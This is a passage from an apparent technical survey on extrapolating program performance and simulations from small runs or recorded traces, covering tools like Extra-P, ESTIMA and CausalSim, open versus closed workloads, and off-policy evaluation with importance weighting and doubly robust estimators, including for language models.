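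T(p) = 100/p + 2 + 0.05p

The first term is work that the processors share, the second is work they cannot share, and the third is coordination overhead, which grows with each added processor. Someone runs the program on 1, 2, 4 and 8 processors and fits the simpler formula 100/p + 2.2.

| Processors | True time (s) | Fitted time (s) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102.05 | 102.20 | +0.1% |
| 2 | 52.10 | 52.20 | +0.2% |
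| 4 | 27.20 | 27.20 | 0% |
| 8 | 14.90 | 14.70 | −1.3% |
| 32 | 6.73 | 5.33 | −21% |
| 128 | 9.18 | 2.98 | −68% |

The curve fits the measurements very well, but at 128 processors it predicts a run time of 3.0 seconds when the actual time is 9.2 seconds. The program is fastest on about 45 processors and slows down after that, while the predicted time keeps falling.

Adding a term proportional to p to the formula would solve this if the measurements were perfect, but real timings vary from run to run. If the four measured times happened to be 102.2, 52.2, 27.2 and 14.7 seconds, each within 1.4% of the truth, the best coefficient for the extra term would be exactly zero. If the errors went the other way, giving 101.9, 52.0, 27.2 and 15.1 seconds, the coefficient would be 0.1, and the prediction for 128 processors would be 15.4 seconds. The same small amount of noise is compatible with predictions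 from 3.0 to 15.4 seconds, and the quality of the fit can't show which is right, but one run on 32 processors could.

Calotoiu and colleagues found a real case when they used Extra-P to model the time Sweep3D spends sending messages. With training runs of up to 2,048 processes, the modelled time was constant. When they added runs of up to 8,192, the model gained a term that grows as √p log p, because the larger runs showed the delay in messages leaving a group of processors on one board. The error at 262,144 processes fell from 29% to 15.4%. Sending takes only 0.4% of the run time at that scale, so the mistake did little harm.

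Measuring parts of the program separately makes such a term easier to find. In the example, coordination takes only 0.4 of the 14.9 seconds at 8 processors, which is easy to miss in the total. A separate timer for coordination would read 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 seconds, which is clearly increasing. Extra-P gets some of this benefit by fitting each function separately.

A program's code can also help identify which parameters affect its running time. Copik, Wicki and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Clean Performance Models from Tainted Programs*, point out that a method that uses only timings can't distinguish a parameter's effect from noise. They extend Extra-P with taint analysis, a computer security technique that labels a program's inputs and follows the labels through a run. If the label for the number of processors, p, never reaches the condition that ends a loop, the number of iterations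 doesn't depend on p, and Extra-P can drop that dependence from its candidates. If the label does reach the condition, the analysis still can't tell whether the number of iterations grows as p, p² or log p. A loop's time may also grow while its number of iterations stays constant, which is a sign that processors are competing for memory.

Small runs can also mislead by showing effects that disappear at larger scales. In *Application Performance Modeling via Tensor Completion* (2022), predictions for a broadcast operation on more nodes lost accuracy partly because the model had learned ups and downs that occur only at small scale.

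### Extrapolating the trace

A fitted run time doesn't show which processor sends what to whom, and a simulator of a new network needs that information. In *ScalaExtrap*, Wu and Mueller therefore record a program on several small sets of nodes and extrapolate the trace that a larger set would have produced.

Suppose a program runs on a square grid of nodes, numbered row by row from 1. The node in the bottom right corner sends a message to the right, which wraps round to the first node in the same row. In traces from 4 × 4, 5 × 5 and 6 × 6 grids, this message goes to nodes 13, 21 and 31 respectively. ScalaExtrap assumes that the destination is c₂s² + c₁s + c₀, where s is the side length of the grid. The three traces give three equations, whose solution is c₂ = 1, c₁ = −1 and c₀ = 1. For a 10 × 10 grid, the predicted destination is therefore 100 − 10 + 1 = 91, which is the first node in the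 last row.

This works only for regular programs, in which every node runs the same code on different data, the nodes are numbered row by row, and messages go either to fixed positions in the grid or to every node. For these programs, the extrapolated messages matched those in real traces almost perfectly. In one program, some extrapolated messages were up to 13% too small because the source code divides whole numbers and discards the remainder.

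The computing time between messages again requires curve fitting. Wu and Mueller choose among four curves: a constant, a straight line, k/n, and k/n plus a constant, where n is the number of nodes. ScalaExtrap treats any slope below a set threshold as zero, which keeps noise from producing a false trend but could also discard a small real one.

To test the extrapolated times, they replayed the traces on up to 16,384 nodes of an IBM Blue Gene/P. The replay software sleeps where the program would compute and sends real messages of the right size. The total time was within 10% of the original program's in most cases, and sometimes within 2%. Because the messages travelled over the target machine's own network, the test shows that the extrapolated traces are accurate, but not how accurate the results would have been with a simulated network.

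The exception was IS, a sorting program, for which accuracy was only 66% to 83%. Part of the reason is that its processes finish at irregular times. ScalaExtrap also missed a constant term in the computation time. On n nodes, the main computation in IS has a long phase that shrinks as 1/n and a short phase that takes about the same time whatever n is. In the small runs the long phase took up nearly all of the computation time, so ScalaExtrap fitted k/n with no constant, and the times it predicted were too short at every larger size.

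The effect of leaving out messages can also be hard to see in a small run. Another benchmark, MG, has both regular and irregular patterns of messages. ScalaExtrap can't extrapolate the irregular pattern, so Wu and Mueller dropped those messages. Under weak scaling, this removed fewer than 5% of events. Under strong scaling, the number of regular messages fell as each node's share of the problem shrank, but the number of irregular ones did not. The simplified trace kept 97% of the send operations at 64 nodes but only 78% at 1,024.

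Carrington, Laurenzano and Tiwari (2013), in *Inferring Large-Scale Computation Behavior via Trace Extrapolation*, extrapolated traces of computation, as ScalaExtrap does for messages. They recorded features of a program at several small core counts, such as its cache hit rate and amount of arithmetic, and extended each feature to larger core counts with the best-fitting curve from a fixed set. They then ran performance models on both extrapolated and real traces and compared the results. The errors were below 5% for two full-scale scientific programs, SPECFEM3D and UH3D. Tracking cache behavior separately should help with programs like CG, whose total time gave a misleading trend, but neither test program was CG.

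### Extrapolating the causes of waiting

*ESTIMA*, by Chatzopoulos, Dragojević and Guerraoui, applies separate measurement to programs that share memory on one computer. A stalled cycle is a tick of the processor's clock on which a core does no useful work, for instance because it is waiting for data from memory. Modern processors count stalled cycles by cause. Software can add its own counts, such as time spent waiting for a lock or doing work that the program later discards.

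ESTIMA runs the program on one core, two cores and so on, up to all the cores of the available machine. For each cause of stalling, it fits several types of curve to the stalls measured at lower core counts and keeps the one that best predicts the stalls measured at the highest core counts. It then extends the chosen curves to larger core counts, adds them up, divides by the number of cores, and converts stalls into seconds with a factor that it also extrapolates from the measured runs.

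Their main example is *intruder*, a program that scans network traffic for attacks. In runs on up to 12 cores of a 48-core machine, it gets faster with each added core, and total stalls per core fall. Extrapolating either trend predicts further speedup. But stalls from some causes are already rising. By extrapolating these, ESTIMA correctly predicts that the program will slow down on more cores.

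| Program | Measured on | Predicted for | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| memcached, a data cache for web servers | 3 cores of a desktop | 20-core server | below 30% |
| SQLite, a database | 4 cores of a desktop | 24-core server | below 26% |
| raytrace | 12 cores | 13–48 cores of the same machine | 4.6% |
| intruder | 12 cores | 13–48 cores of the same machine | 31.9% |
| kmeans | 12 cores | 13–48 cores of the same machine | 50.9% |
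| streamcluster | 12 cores | 13–48 cores of the same machine | 88.8% |

Chatzopoulos and colleagues measured 19 benchmarks on 12 cores and used ESTIMA to predict their run times on up to 48. For 14 of the benchmarks, the error never exceeded 25%. They report that ESTIMA correctly predicted whether each program would keep getting faster as cores were added, including kmeans, whose real run time jumps up and down between neighbouring core counts while the predicted curve is smooth.

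ESTIMA predicted streamcluster poorly from measurements on 12 cores because no counter showed signs of what happens beyond about 30 cores, where threads wait much longer for each other and the memory system runs out of capacity. With measurements on 24 cores, the prediction was much better. Even the poor prediction included a slowdown and listed the stalls responsible, which led Chatzopoulos and colleagues to a type of lock in the code. Replacing it cut the run time by up to 74%.

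ESTIMA's errors were often larger when it extrapolated from 10 cores to 20 on an Intel machine than from 12 to 48 on the AMD machine. Each AMD processor contains two chips, so even the 12-core runs included the extra delay of fetching data from memory attached to another chip. On the Intel machine, that delay first appears at the eleventh core, when the program spreads to a second processor. Predictions improved once the measurements included a few cores from the second processor.

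### Changing the settings

Environments can differ in ways other than scale, such as memory speed. *Aneto* (2026) predicts how many clock cycles per instruction a program will need if memory becomes slower, using patterns shared by many other programs. On AMD's Zen 5 processor, the median error was 1.3% within the measured range. At eight times the normal memory delay, the median error was 14.8%, and the prediction was off by more than 42% for one program in ten. Across five processors and three simulated ones, the median error at eight times the delay ranged from 11.6% to 18.2%.

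Memory delay is a single number that one can raise gradually, but software such as a database or a video encoder has dozens of options. Just 20 on/off options give 1,048,576 configurations. A developer who has measured a few hundred of them on one machine would rather not start over on the next. Transfer learning reuses measurements from a setting where they are easy to collect to model one where they are hard to collect, with only a few new runs.

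In the easiest case, a linear correction is enough. Suppose three configurations of an encoder take 10, 20 and 40 seconds on the old machine, and the first two take 7 and 12 seconds on the new one. The line through those two points is new time = 0.5 × old time + 2, which predicts 22 seconds for the third configuration. Two new measurements then update the whole model, and the fastest configuration on the old machine remains the fastest on the new one.

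The correction fails when an option has a different effect in the new environment. Compressing data before writing it saves time if the disk is slow but adds time if the disk is fast, so moving to a faster disk can reverse the order of two configurations. A line with a positive slope can't predict that reversal because it preserves their order. The old measurements may still show that compression and two other options matter and that the remaining 17 have no effect. The developer can then measure all eight combinations of those three on/off options on the new machine.

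In *Transfer Learning for Performance Modeling of Configurable Systems* (2017), Jamshidi and colleagues examined when each case occurs by studying four software systems under changes of hardware, workload and version. After small changes, such as a workload of the same kind, a linear transformation of the old model worked. After severe changes, such as a very different workload, knowledge from the old environment was useful only for making new measurements more efficient, for example by identifying the influential options. Their *Learning to Sample* (2018) builds on the second finding by using the old environment to decide which configurations to measure in the new one.

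A list of influential options can be wrong if it comes from correlations. Suppose a server has two caching policies. Under policy A it has 100 cache misses and handles 50 requests per second, and under policy B it has 200 misses and handles 80 requests, because B is better in other ways. In the combined data, more misses go with more requests, even though additional misses slow the server down under either policy. A regression of requests on misses alone therefore gets the wrong sign, and its predictions will fail on a machine that always uses policy B.

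*Unicorn* (2022) tries to avoid this by learning a causal graph, in which arrows lead from options through internal events such as cache misses to performance. It then picks more configurations to measure and updates the graph with the results. *CAMEO* (2023) looks for causal relations that stay the same in the old and new environments, and uses them to narrow the search for a fast configuration in the new one. Finding a fast configuration is easier than accurately predicting the run time of every configuration. Formulas for causal transport go further by specifying which measurements in one environment are enough to calculate an effect in another.

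Simpler options are also still in use. *Data-Driven Prediction of Optimal MPI Rank Placement and Node Count* (2026) uses fluid-flow simulations that engineers have timed on a few meshes, the grids of cells that represent the space around an object. For a new mesh, it compares reusing the configuration that worked best before with using one predicted by a learned model.

Like a fitted curve, a causal graph misses effects that are absent from the measurements. If the old machine never ran out of memory, the measurements don't show that the buffer-size option can exhaust memory, so the graph will have no arrow for that effect.

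## Why replay fails when the system affects its own trace

Trace-driven simulation also depends on a missing arrow, but here the simulator's builders leave it out on purpose. *CausalSim* (Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues, 2022) describes such a simulation with four quantities. The action a is what the simulated part of the system does, such as the video quality a streaming player requests. The hidden conditions u are the state of everything outside that part, which nobody records or simulates. The trace m records how the rest of the system behaved. The outcome o is the state of the simulated part, such as how many seconds of video the player has buffered.

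In an ordinary replay, one arrow runs from u to m, and two more run from m and a to o. No arrow runs from a to m. That absence is the exogenous trace assumption: the recording would have come out the same whatever the simulated part did. With the arrow added, the system follows two equations:

mₜ = F(aₜ, uₜ)

oₜ₊₁ = G(oₜ, mₜ, aₜ)

A replay handles the second equation correctly, because it recomputes the outcome with the new action. But it keeps the old m, which came from the old action.

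The assumption allows the action to depend on the conditions. A player that lowers its quality after a slow minute makes a and u correlated, but the trace is still valid as long as the chosen quality doesn't change what the trace records.

Replay assumes that the system does not affect its own trace. This is nearly true when testing cache designs, one of the oldest uses of replay. A single-threaded program generally touches the same addresses in the same order whether memory takes 80 or 90 nanoseconds to respond, so one address trace can serve for many designs. *Trace-Driven Memory Simulation*, by Uhlig and Mudge, mentions memory studies based on traces from as early as 1966. The assumption is plainly false when a driving log is replayed and the simulated car does something new, because the surrounding cars repeat their recorded movements instead of reacting to it.

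### Threads that compete for a lock

When a program has several threads, the speed of memory can also change which addresses each thread accesses. Suppose two threads take jobs from a shared list, and a lock lets only one of them use the list at a time. The first to arrive gets job 1 and the other gets job 2. In the recorded run, thread 1 arrived first. With a different memory system, thread 2 arrives first, takes job 1, and works through the addresses that the trace lists under thread 1. A simulation that replays the trace through the two threads' caches would then give each thread the other's data.

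Holliday and Ellis (1992), in *Accuracy of memory reference traces of parallel computations in trace-drive simulation*, proposed recording the possible paths through the program instead of the addresses from one run. They call this record the intrinsic trace of a process. The simulator works out each process's next address from its intrinsic trace and the loads and stores that have already happened in the simulated run. For some programs this isn't enough, and the simulator has to rerun part of the program. They call a program graph-traceable if the simulator never has to rerun any of it.

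Even if each thread does the same work whatever order the threads run in, that order can change how long the program takes. *SynchroTrace* (Nilakantan, Sangaiah and colleagues) gives an example in which two threads each work alone, pass through a locked section, work alone again, and meet at a barrier. Suppose the locked section takes 3 ms for each thread, and the work after it takes 8 ms for thread 0 and 2 ms for thread 1. In the recorded run, thread 0 reaches the lock after 4 ms and thread 1 after 5 ms. On the new machine, slower memory delays thread 0's arrival at the lock until 6 ms.

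| Time in ms | Recorded run | New machine, replaying the recorded lock order | New machine, what really happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thread 0 reaches the lock | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Thread 1 reaches the lock | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Thread 0 reaches the barrier | 15 | 17 | 19 |
| Thread 1 reaches the barrier | 12 | 14 | 10 |

The 2 ms delay lengthens the phase by 4 ms because the thread with more work left now gets the lock second. Replaying the recorded order predicts an increase of only 2 ms, and it keeps thread 1 waiting for 1 ms while the lock is free.

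ExtraP avoids this problem because its programs synchronise only at barriers that all threads share. SynchroTrace handles locks by recording what can make a thread wait, but not the waits themselves. Its trace for each thread contains three kinds of event. A computation event gives the number of arithmetic operations and the memory addresses used. A synchronisation event gives the type of call, such as taking a lock, and identifies the lock. A communication event records that the thread read data another thread had written, and identifies the event that wrote it. During replay, the threads advance at the speed of the simulated machine, and the simulator calculates how long each one waits.

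Nilakantan and colleagues used SynchroTrace to compare designs for multicore chips. Its results were equivalent to those of gem5, which simulates the whole machine, including the operating system, and it ran about 7.5 times as fast on average. But SynchroTrace stores each thread's computations and addresses in the order the thread performed them, so each thread does the same work in every replay. In the job list example, thread 2 would still process job 2 even if it reached the list first. SynchroTrace also detects locks only when the program uses standard threading calls, and it can't record the order of memory accesses inside the operating system.

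The operating system also makes choices that depend on timing. *Variability in Architectural Simulations of Multi-threaded Workloads* (Alameldeen and Wood, 2003) simulated a 16-processor machine running a database and varied its memory response time from 80 to 90 nanoseconds. The run with 84-nanosecond memory was 7% faster than the run with 81-nanosecond memory. After about 560,000 clock cycles, the operating system had made completely different decisions in the two runs about which threads to run.

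Alameldeen and Wood compared two cache designs by simulating each one twenty times, varying only tiny random delays to memory accesses. One design was slightly better on average, but picking a single run of each at random would have led to the wrong choice 31% of the time. These were full simulations with no recorded trace, so the variation came from the workload. A trace records only one run, so even a perfect replay on both designs could favour the worse one if the recorded order of events happened to suit it.

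The main alternative to replay is execution-driven simulation. *The CacheMire Test Bench* (Brorsson, Dahlgren and colleagues, 1993) describes this as running the program itself on a host computer and passing control to the simulator at events such as references to shared memory. The simulated timing then determines the order in which threads take a lock. But such simulations can be very slow. Alameldeen and Wood estimated that simulating their 16-processor machine in detail took about 24,000 times as long as running it, so simulating one minute of database activity would take more than 16 days.

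### Requests that arrive at recorded times

A web server's log lists when each request arrived. Testing a new server by sending it the same requests at the same times gives the wrong delays if the original users waited for replies before sending more requests.

Suppose the old server takes half a second to answer, and its only user sends the next request half a second after each reply. The log then shows one request per second. The new server takes 2 seconds per request. If the log is replayed on it, requests still arrive once a second, so a queue builds up and the 100th request waits 101 seconds for its reply. The real user would wait 2 seconds each time and send requests less often, taking about 250 seconds to complete 100 of them.

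*Open Versus Closed* (Schroeder, Wierman and Harchol-Balter, 2006) calls a stream of requests closed if a new request comes only after an earlier one has finished, and open if requests arrive regardless. The user in the example produces a closed stream, and the replay turns it into an open one. Testing with a closed stream when the real one is open makes a server look better than it is. If the real requests come from thousands of people who each follow a link, they keep arriving while the server is slow, but a test with 50 simulated users who each wait for a reply can never have more than 50 requests in the queue.

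To measure the difference, Schroeder and colleagues sent an Apache web server requests from one day of the 1998 football World Cup. For the open stream, they used the recorded arrival times and file names. For the closed stream, they kept only the sequence of file names and had 50 simulated users request the files with pauses in between. They adjusted the pauses so that the server was equally busy in both tests, but the response times still differed by orders of magnitude when the server was heavily loaded. Adding simulated users narrows the gap slowly. In simulations where request sizes varied widely, a closed stream from 1,000 users still had much shorter response times than an open one.

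The type of stream can also determine whether an improvement seems worth making. In a simulation based on a trace from a large auction site, serving short requests first, rather than in order of arrival, made little difference to the average response time with a closed stream. With an open stream, it cut the average response time by more than a factor of ten once the server was busy more than 70% of the time.

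The reason is easiest to see with closed users who never pause. By Little's law, the average number of requests in the system, N, equals the rate at which the server completes them, X, times the average response time, T:

N = X × T

Here N is the fixed number of users. In the long run X is fixed too, because the server is always busy and completes essentially the same set of requests whatever their order. T must therefore be the same for every scheduling rule. With an open stream, N can change, so a rule that serves short requests first can reduce both N and T.

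Many websites have users who fit neither the open nor the closed model. They arrive independently, make a few requests, and leave, waiting for each reply before making the next request. If a user makes another request after each reply with probability p, the average visit has 1/(1 − p) requests, or four when p is 0.75. As a rule of thumb, Schroeder and colleagues suggest that such a system behaves like an open one if visits average up to five requests, and like a closed one if they average ten or more.

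A better replay for such a site would keep the recorded start of each visit and time the later requests from the new server's replies. But a web log doesn't mark where visits begin. The usual method is to group requests from the same internet address until a gap exceeds a chosen limit. A ten-minute limit will produce longer visits than a one-minute limit from the same log, so the choice can change which side of the rule of thumb the test falls on.

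Users of replay tools may not know whether their tool generates a closed or an open stream. Schroeder and colleagues list seven tools for playing back web requests, of which five generate closed streams and two generate open ones. They found it quite difficult to work out which type many of the workload generators in their survey used.

### A video player that changes the speed it measures

Video streaming has the same problem, but its logs don't include the quantity needed to fix it. A streaming service cuts a video into chunks of a few seconds and stores each chunk at several quality levels. An adaptive bitrate algorithm chooses the quality of the next chunk, usually based on the recent download speed, the amount of video in the player's buffer, or both. If the buffer runs out before the next chunk arrives, the video stalls.

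Suppose the network path can carry 8 Mbit/s, but each download starts with a half-second delay before any data arrives. A cautious algorithm requests a 2 Mbit chunk. The download takes 0.5 + 2/8 = 0.75 seconds, so the logged speed is 2/0.75 = 2.67 Mbit/s.

A developer uses this log to test an algorithm that would have requested a larger chunk of 16 Mbit. At the recorded speed, the chunk would take 16/2.67 = 6 seconds. With 5 seconds of video in the buffer, the replay predicts a stall of 1 second. On the real path, the chunk takes 0.5 + 16/8 = 2.5 seconds, and the player has 2.5 seconds of video left when it arrives.

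The error has the opposite sign if the ambitious algorithm made the recording. Its 16 Mbit chunk would download at 6.4 Mbit/s. Replaying that speed for a 2 Mbit chunk gives a download time of 0.31 seconds, but the true time is 0.75 seconds. Small chunks therefore look faster than they are, whereas a trace from a cautious algorithm makes large chunks look riskier than they are.

The lost half-second represents the time a connection needs to build up speed. In Alomar and colleagues' simulated player, each download starts with two packets in transit and increases that number from there. A small chunk can finish downloading before the connection uses the path's full capacity.

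One wrong download time can also lead to wrong choices afterwards. After the predicted stall, the simulated player has only the newly arrived chunk in its buffer, so an algorithm that uses the buffer level to choose quality would probably choose low quality next. The real player would have another 2.5 seconds of video in its buffer, so the algorithm might stay with high quality.

If the trace contained the capacity of the path and the time lost at the start, the replay would give the right answer, because the choice of chunk affects neither. Similarly, SynchroTrace works by recording locks instead of waits, and a web test can keep users' pauses instead of their arrival times. But a player logs only the speed it achieved, so the capacity of the path is one of the hidden conditions u.

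### The same error in real streaming data

Alomar and colleagues looked for this error in data from Puffer, a research system that streams live television to the public and randomly assigns each session to one of several adaptive bitrate algorithms. They used ten months of data, from July 2020 to June 2021, on five algorithms and more than 230,000 sessions over slow connections. The sessions contained more than 56 million chunk downloads and 3.5 years of video.

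They treated one algorithm, called BBA, as if it were new, and tried to predict how full its users' buffers would be from traces recorded under the other algorithms. No one can check such a prediction for a single session, because no session ran twice under identical conditions. But users were assigned to algorithms at random, so each algorithm's users should have had the same mix of network paths. If the replay is accurate, the predicted distribution of buffer levels should match the distribution among BBA's actual users.

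Their replay takes the speed recorded for each chunk as given. Apart from a correction for when the buffer is full, it updates the buffer like this:

bₜ₊₁ = max(0, bₜ − sₜ / cₜ) + T

Here bₜ is the number of seconds of video in the buffer, sₜ the size of the chunk that BBA chooses, cₜ the download speed recorded in the trace, and T the length of a chunk in seconds. When Alomar and colleagues replayed traces from an algorithm called BOLA2, the buffer levels they predicted for BBA were closer to those of BOLA2 users than to those of BBA users.

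To test whether the formula was too simple, they also trained a neural network on the logs, leaving out those from BBA. The network predicted the download time and the next buffer level from the current buffer level, the recorded speed and the chunk size. Its predictions for BBA were also closer to BOLA2.

The recorded speeds clearly differed between users of BOLA2 and users of BBA, even though random assignment had given both groups the same mix of network paths. The algorithms must have caused the difference, which is why replay failed. The causal graph therefore has an arrow from the algorithm, a, to the recorded speed, m.

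The errors were large enough to matter to someone choosing an algorithm. Alomar and colleagues left out three algorithms in turn and predicted each one's stall rate, the share of time a user spends waiting with the video paused. The replay was off by 49% to 68% and the neural network by 29% to 187%. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because, with the logs they had, the researchers had to reconstruct the stalls using a formula that inflated every algorithm's stall rate by 26% to 31%.

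Replay still worked when the old and new algorithms made similar choices, as they did in about 30% of the pairs that Alomar and colleagues tested. For example, predictions for BOLA1 were good when the traces came from BOLA2, a revised version of it, and poor when they came from any of the other three algorithms. A developer making a small change to an existing algorithm may therefore get usable predictions from its old traces. The error grows with the difference between the chosen bitrates, so replay is least reliable for the new ideas that a developer would most like to test this way.

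### Why more logs of the same kind don't help

In every row of the logs used to train the neural network, the recorded speed came from downloading the chunk in that row, so download time equals chunk size divided by recorded speed by definition. A network can fit every row by learning this division, which is exactly what the replay does. The rule fails only when the chunk size comes from one algorithm and the speed from another, and none of the millions of rows in the logs has that combination. In the example with the 16 Mbit chunk, a million more recordings of 2 Mbit chunks on that path would still lead to a prediction of 6 seconds.

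In a second, clearer example, Alomar and colleagues simulated a system that sends jobs to eight servers of different speeds, and recorded how long each job took on its assigned server. They asked how long the jobs would have taken under a different assignment rule. A plain replay would reuse the recorded times, which amounts to assuming that all eight servers are equally fast.

They gave a neural network the recorded time and the server for which they wanted a prediction. During training, that server was always the one that had produced the recorded time, so the network could predict perfectly by copying that time. When they tested it on new assignment rules, its median error was 124.3% for processing times and 467.8% for total delays, which include time spent in the queue.

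In both cases, the logs record the result of only one action at each moment, not what other actions would have done under the same conditions. More sessions add more moments, each with one result, which reduces random error but doesn't change the bias.

Comparing sessions in which players chose different chunk sizes is also risky, because the choice depends on the path. Suppose players on 8 Mbit/s paths choose 16 Mbit chunks, players on 2 Mbit/s paths choose 2 Mbit chunks, and every download still loses half a second. The logged speeds are then 6.4 and 1.33 Mbit/s, as if larger chunks made downloads 4.8 times as fast. On the 8 Mbit/s path, choosing the larger chunk actually raises the speed from 2.67 to 6.4 Mbit/s, a factor of 2.4. The remaining factor of 2 comes from the faster path.

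Randomisation can separate the effect of chunk size on recorded speed from the effect of the network path. If a player sometimes picked the chunk size at random, those sizes would not depend on the path. Puffer instead randomises the algorithm for each session, so every algorithm gets the same mix of paths. CausalSim uses this to estimate the hidden conditions behind each recorded speed.

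## Correcting a trace for how it was collected

Search engine logs pose the same problem as streaming service logs. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) wanted to know how Bing's ads would have performed over a past period if the ad placement software had worked differently. Testing a new version on a random sample of users would answer this, but it requires building that version first, and the experiment typically takes a couple of months. Using logs takes less work and time, but they are easy to misread.

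For example, Bottou and colleagues studied 4,000 pages of search results and found that the apparent effect of a popular top ad on the ad below it reversed when they accounted for the second ad's own predicted popularity. Overall, the second ad got clicks on 7.5% of pages where the software predicted that the top ad would be popular, and on 6.2% of the others. When they split the pages by the second ad's predicted popularity, its click rate was lower where the top ad was predicted to be popular: 4.8% instead of 5.1% in one group, and 15.6% instead of 18.1% in the other. The likely explanation is that people who are shopping click on more ads in every position, and their searches also lead the software to predict more clicks. Accounting for another factor that nobody has thought of could reverse the result again.

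A random choice can't depend on what the user wants, so it avoids this problem. If the old system made some of its choices at random, and the log records how likely each choice was, an analyst can correct for the old system's preferences.

### Reweighting by policy

Off-policy evaluation means estimating how well one policy would do from data recorded under another. Its simplest form multiplies the result of each logged request by an importance weight:

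w = π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)

The correction weights each logged result by π(a | x)/π₀(a | x), where x is the request, a is the action the system took, π₀ is the logging policy and π is the new one. If the new policy would take an action three times as often as the logging policy did, the result counts three times as much. The average of the weighted results estimates how well the new policy would have done.

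Suppose a system handled 1,000 requests. It chose action A with probability 0.9 and action B with probability 0.1, whatever the request. The new policy would choose B 90% of the time.

| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Logged requests | 900 | 100 |
| Successes | 720 (80%) | 60 (60%) |
| Probability under the logging policy | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability under the new policy | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Importance weight | 0.11 | 9 |

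The unweighted success rate in the log is 78%. The weighted rate is (720 × 0.11 + 60 × 9) / 1,000 = 62%, the rate the new policy would achieve if each action kept its success rate.

This estimate depends almost entirely on the 100 requests that got action B. The effective sample size measures how much information is left after weighting:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

The effective sample size here is 1,000² / 8,111, or about 123, so the weighted log is roughly as informative as 123 requests handled by the new policy. If both policies were the same, every weight would be 1 and the effective sample size would be 1,000.

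The weighted average also depends on how often B happened to be chosen. If chance had given B to 110 requests instead of 100, with the same success rates, the estimate would have been 67% instead of 62%, because each extra success with B adds 9 to the sum.

### Adding a model of the results

Another approach, called the direct method, is to fit a model that predicts the result of any action on any request, then average its predictions for the actions the new policy would take. It doesn't need the logging policy's probabilities, but its estimate is only as accurate as the model.

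Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, combined the two approaches. Their doubly robust estimator starts from the model's predictions and uses the weights only to correct the model's errors:

V = (1/n) Σ [ r̂(xᵢ, π) + wᵢ (rᵢ − r̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)) ]

The first term is the predicted result of following the new policy on request i. In the second term, rᵢ is the logged result and r̂(xᵢ, aᵢ) is the model's prediction for the logged action.

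Suppose a model predicts 70% success for both actions, which is on average 10 points too low for A and 10 points too high for B. The weighted corrections are +1 point from A and −9 points from B, so the estimate becomes 70 + 1 − 9 = 62%. Now suppose the model is right but the engineers wrongly believe that the old policy chose B 20% of the time. The weights are wrong, but they multiply errors that average zero, so the estimate is still 62%.

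| Estimate of the new policy's success | With the right probabilities | With the wrong probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Weights alone | 62% | 36% |
| Poor model alone | 70% | 70% |
| Poor model, corrected with weights | 62% | 67% |
| Good model, corrected with weights | 62% | 62% |

The estimator is called doubly robust because it is right if either the model or the probabilities are right. Dudík and colleagues show that when both are wrong, the bias is the average product of the two errors. If the model is off by 10 points and the probabilities by 10%, the bias is about 1 point. A good model also reduces error due to chance. In the case where 110 requests got action B, the model's errors still average zero, so the estimate stays at 62%.

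The researchers tested this on nine public classification datasets. For each example, the simulated log contained the result of one randomly chosen label, and they used that log to estimate a classifier's error rate. The weighted and doubly robust estimates were unbiased, and the doubly robust ones varied less. The direct method was much more biased because its linear model fitted the data badly. The conditions suited weighting because the researchers knew the probabilities exactly and every label had the same chance of appearing in the log.

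Weighting also requires overlap, which means that the logging policy must have had some chance of taking any action the new policy might take. If π(a | x) is above zero, π₀(a | x) must be too. If the new policy sometimes chooses a third action, C, that the logging policy never chose, the weight for C would require dividing by zero, and the log has no results for C anyway. The condition applies to each kind of request separately. If the logging policy chose B only for short requests, the log has no results for B on long ones, however many times B appears.

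### Long runs and language models

A run of an AI agent contains many choices, and its weight is the product of the weights for all of them:

w = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) / π₀(aₜ | hₜ)

Here hₜ is everything that happened before step t. The environment's probabilities cancel out of the formula because both policies act in the same environment, so using it doesn't require a model of the website or database the agent works with.

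The effective sample size shrinks with every step. If a run included ten independent choices between A and B, the usable fraction of the log would be 0.123¹⁰, or about 8 in 10 billion. It would take more than a billion logged runs to get as much information as one run of the new policy.

A language model chooses each token, which is a word or part of a word. Even if two models are so similar that correcting for one token leaves 99% of the effective sample, correcting for a 500-token response leaves only 0.7%.

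*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) measured the effective sample size on 4,961 prompts that people had sent to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models. The paper tried to use logged responses from Llama 3.3 70B to evaluate the same model with a different system prompt, a version told to give unhelpful answers, and a larger Llama model. The effective sample was between 0.4% and 0.7% of the log, equivalent to about 20 to 35 responses.

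Landesberg and Narayan also included an exact copy of the logging model with a different random seed. Every weight for the copy should have been 1, but its effective sample was only 26%. They suspect that the software used to recalculate the probability of a logged response doesn't reliably reproduce the model's original probability of writing it. If so, even a developer with access to both models may not have the numbers the method needs.

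When Landesberg and Narayan smoothed the weights, the effective sample size for the new models rose above 80%, but the estimates ranked pairs of models correctly only 47% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A high effective sample size means all the weights are close to 1, so each model's estimate is close to the plain average of the log, which is the same for every model. Smoothing therefore removed most of the information about the new models along with the noise. Landesberg and Narayan attribute the failure to poor coverage. For each new model, they defined a range of typical responses that included 90% of the model's own, but only 19% to 49% of the logged responses fell within it.

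Having the new models answer the same prompts and grading those answers worked much better, ranking 94% of pairs correctly. Adding the logged responses through a doubly robust estimator didn't improve on this. A ranking counted as correct if it matched GPT-5's scores, so the test shows agreement with another model rather than with people. Still, for a single response to an existing prompt, there is little reason to reweight old answers if the new model is available.

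If grading is still the expensive part, old human ratings are worth reusing. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) considers a developer who has human ratings for an old model's responses but only an AI grader's scores for the new model's. A doubly robust estimator would correct those scores using the grader's errors on the old responses, weighting each error by how likely the new model was to write that response. When responses are long, nearly all the weights are close to zero, so the correction is usually close to zero too.

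OTROPE instead converts each prompt and response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then weights the old responses so that, as a group, they resemble the new ones as closely as possible in meaning. If the new model gives more medical advice, the grader's errors on old medical advice count for more. Xiang and colleagues report that OTROPE was more accurate than the existing estimators on simulated and real tasks.

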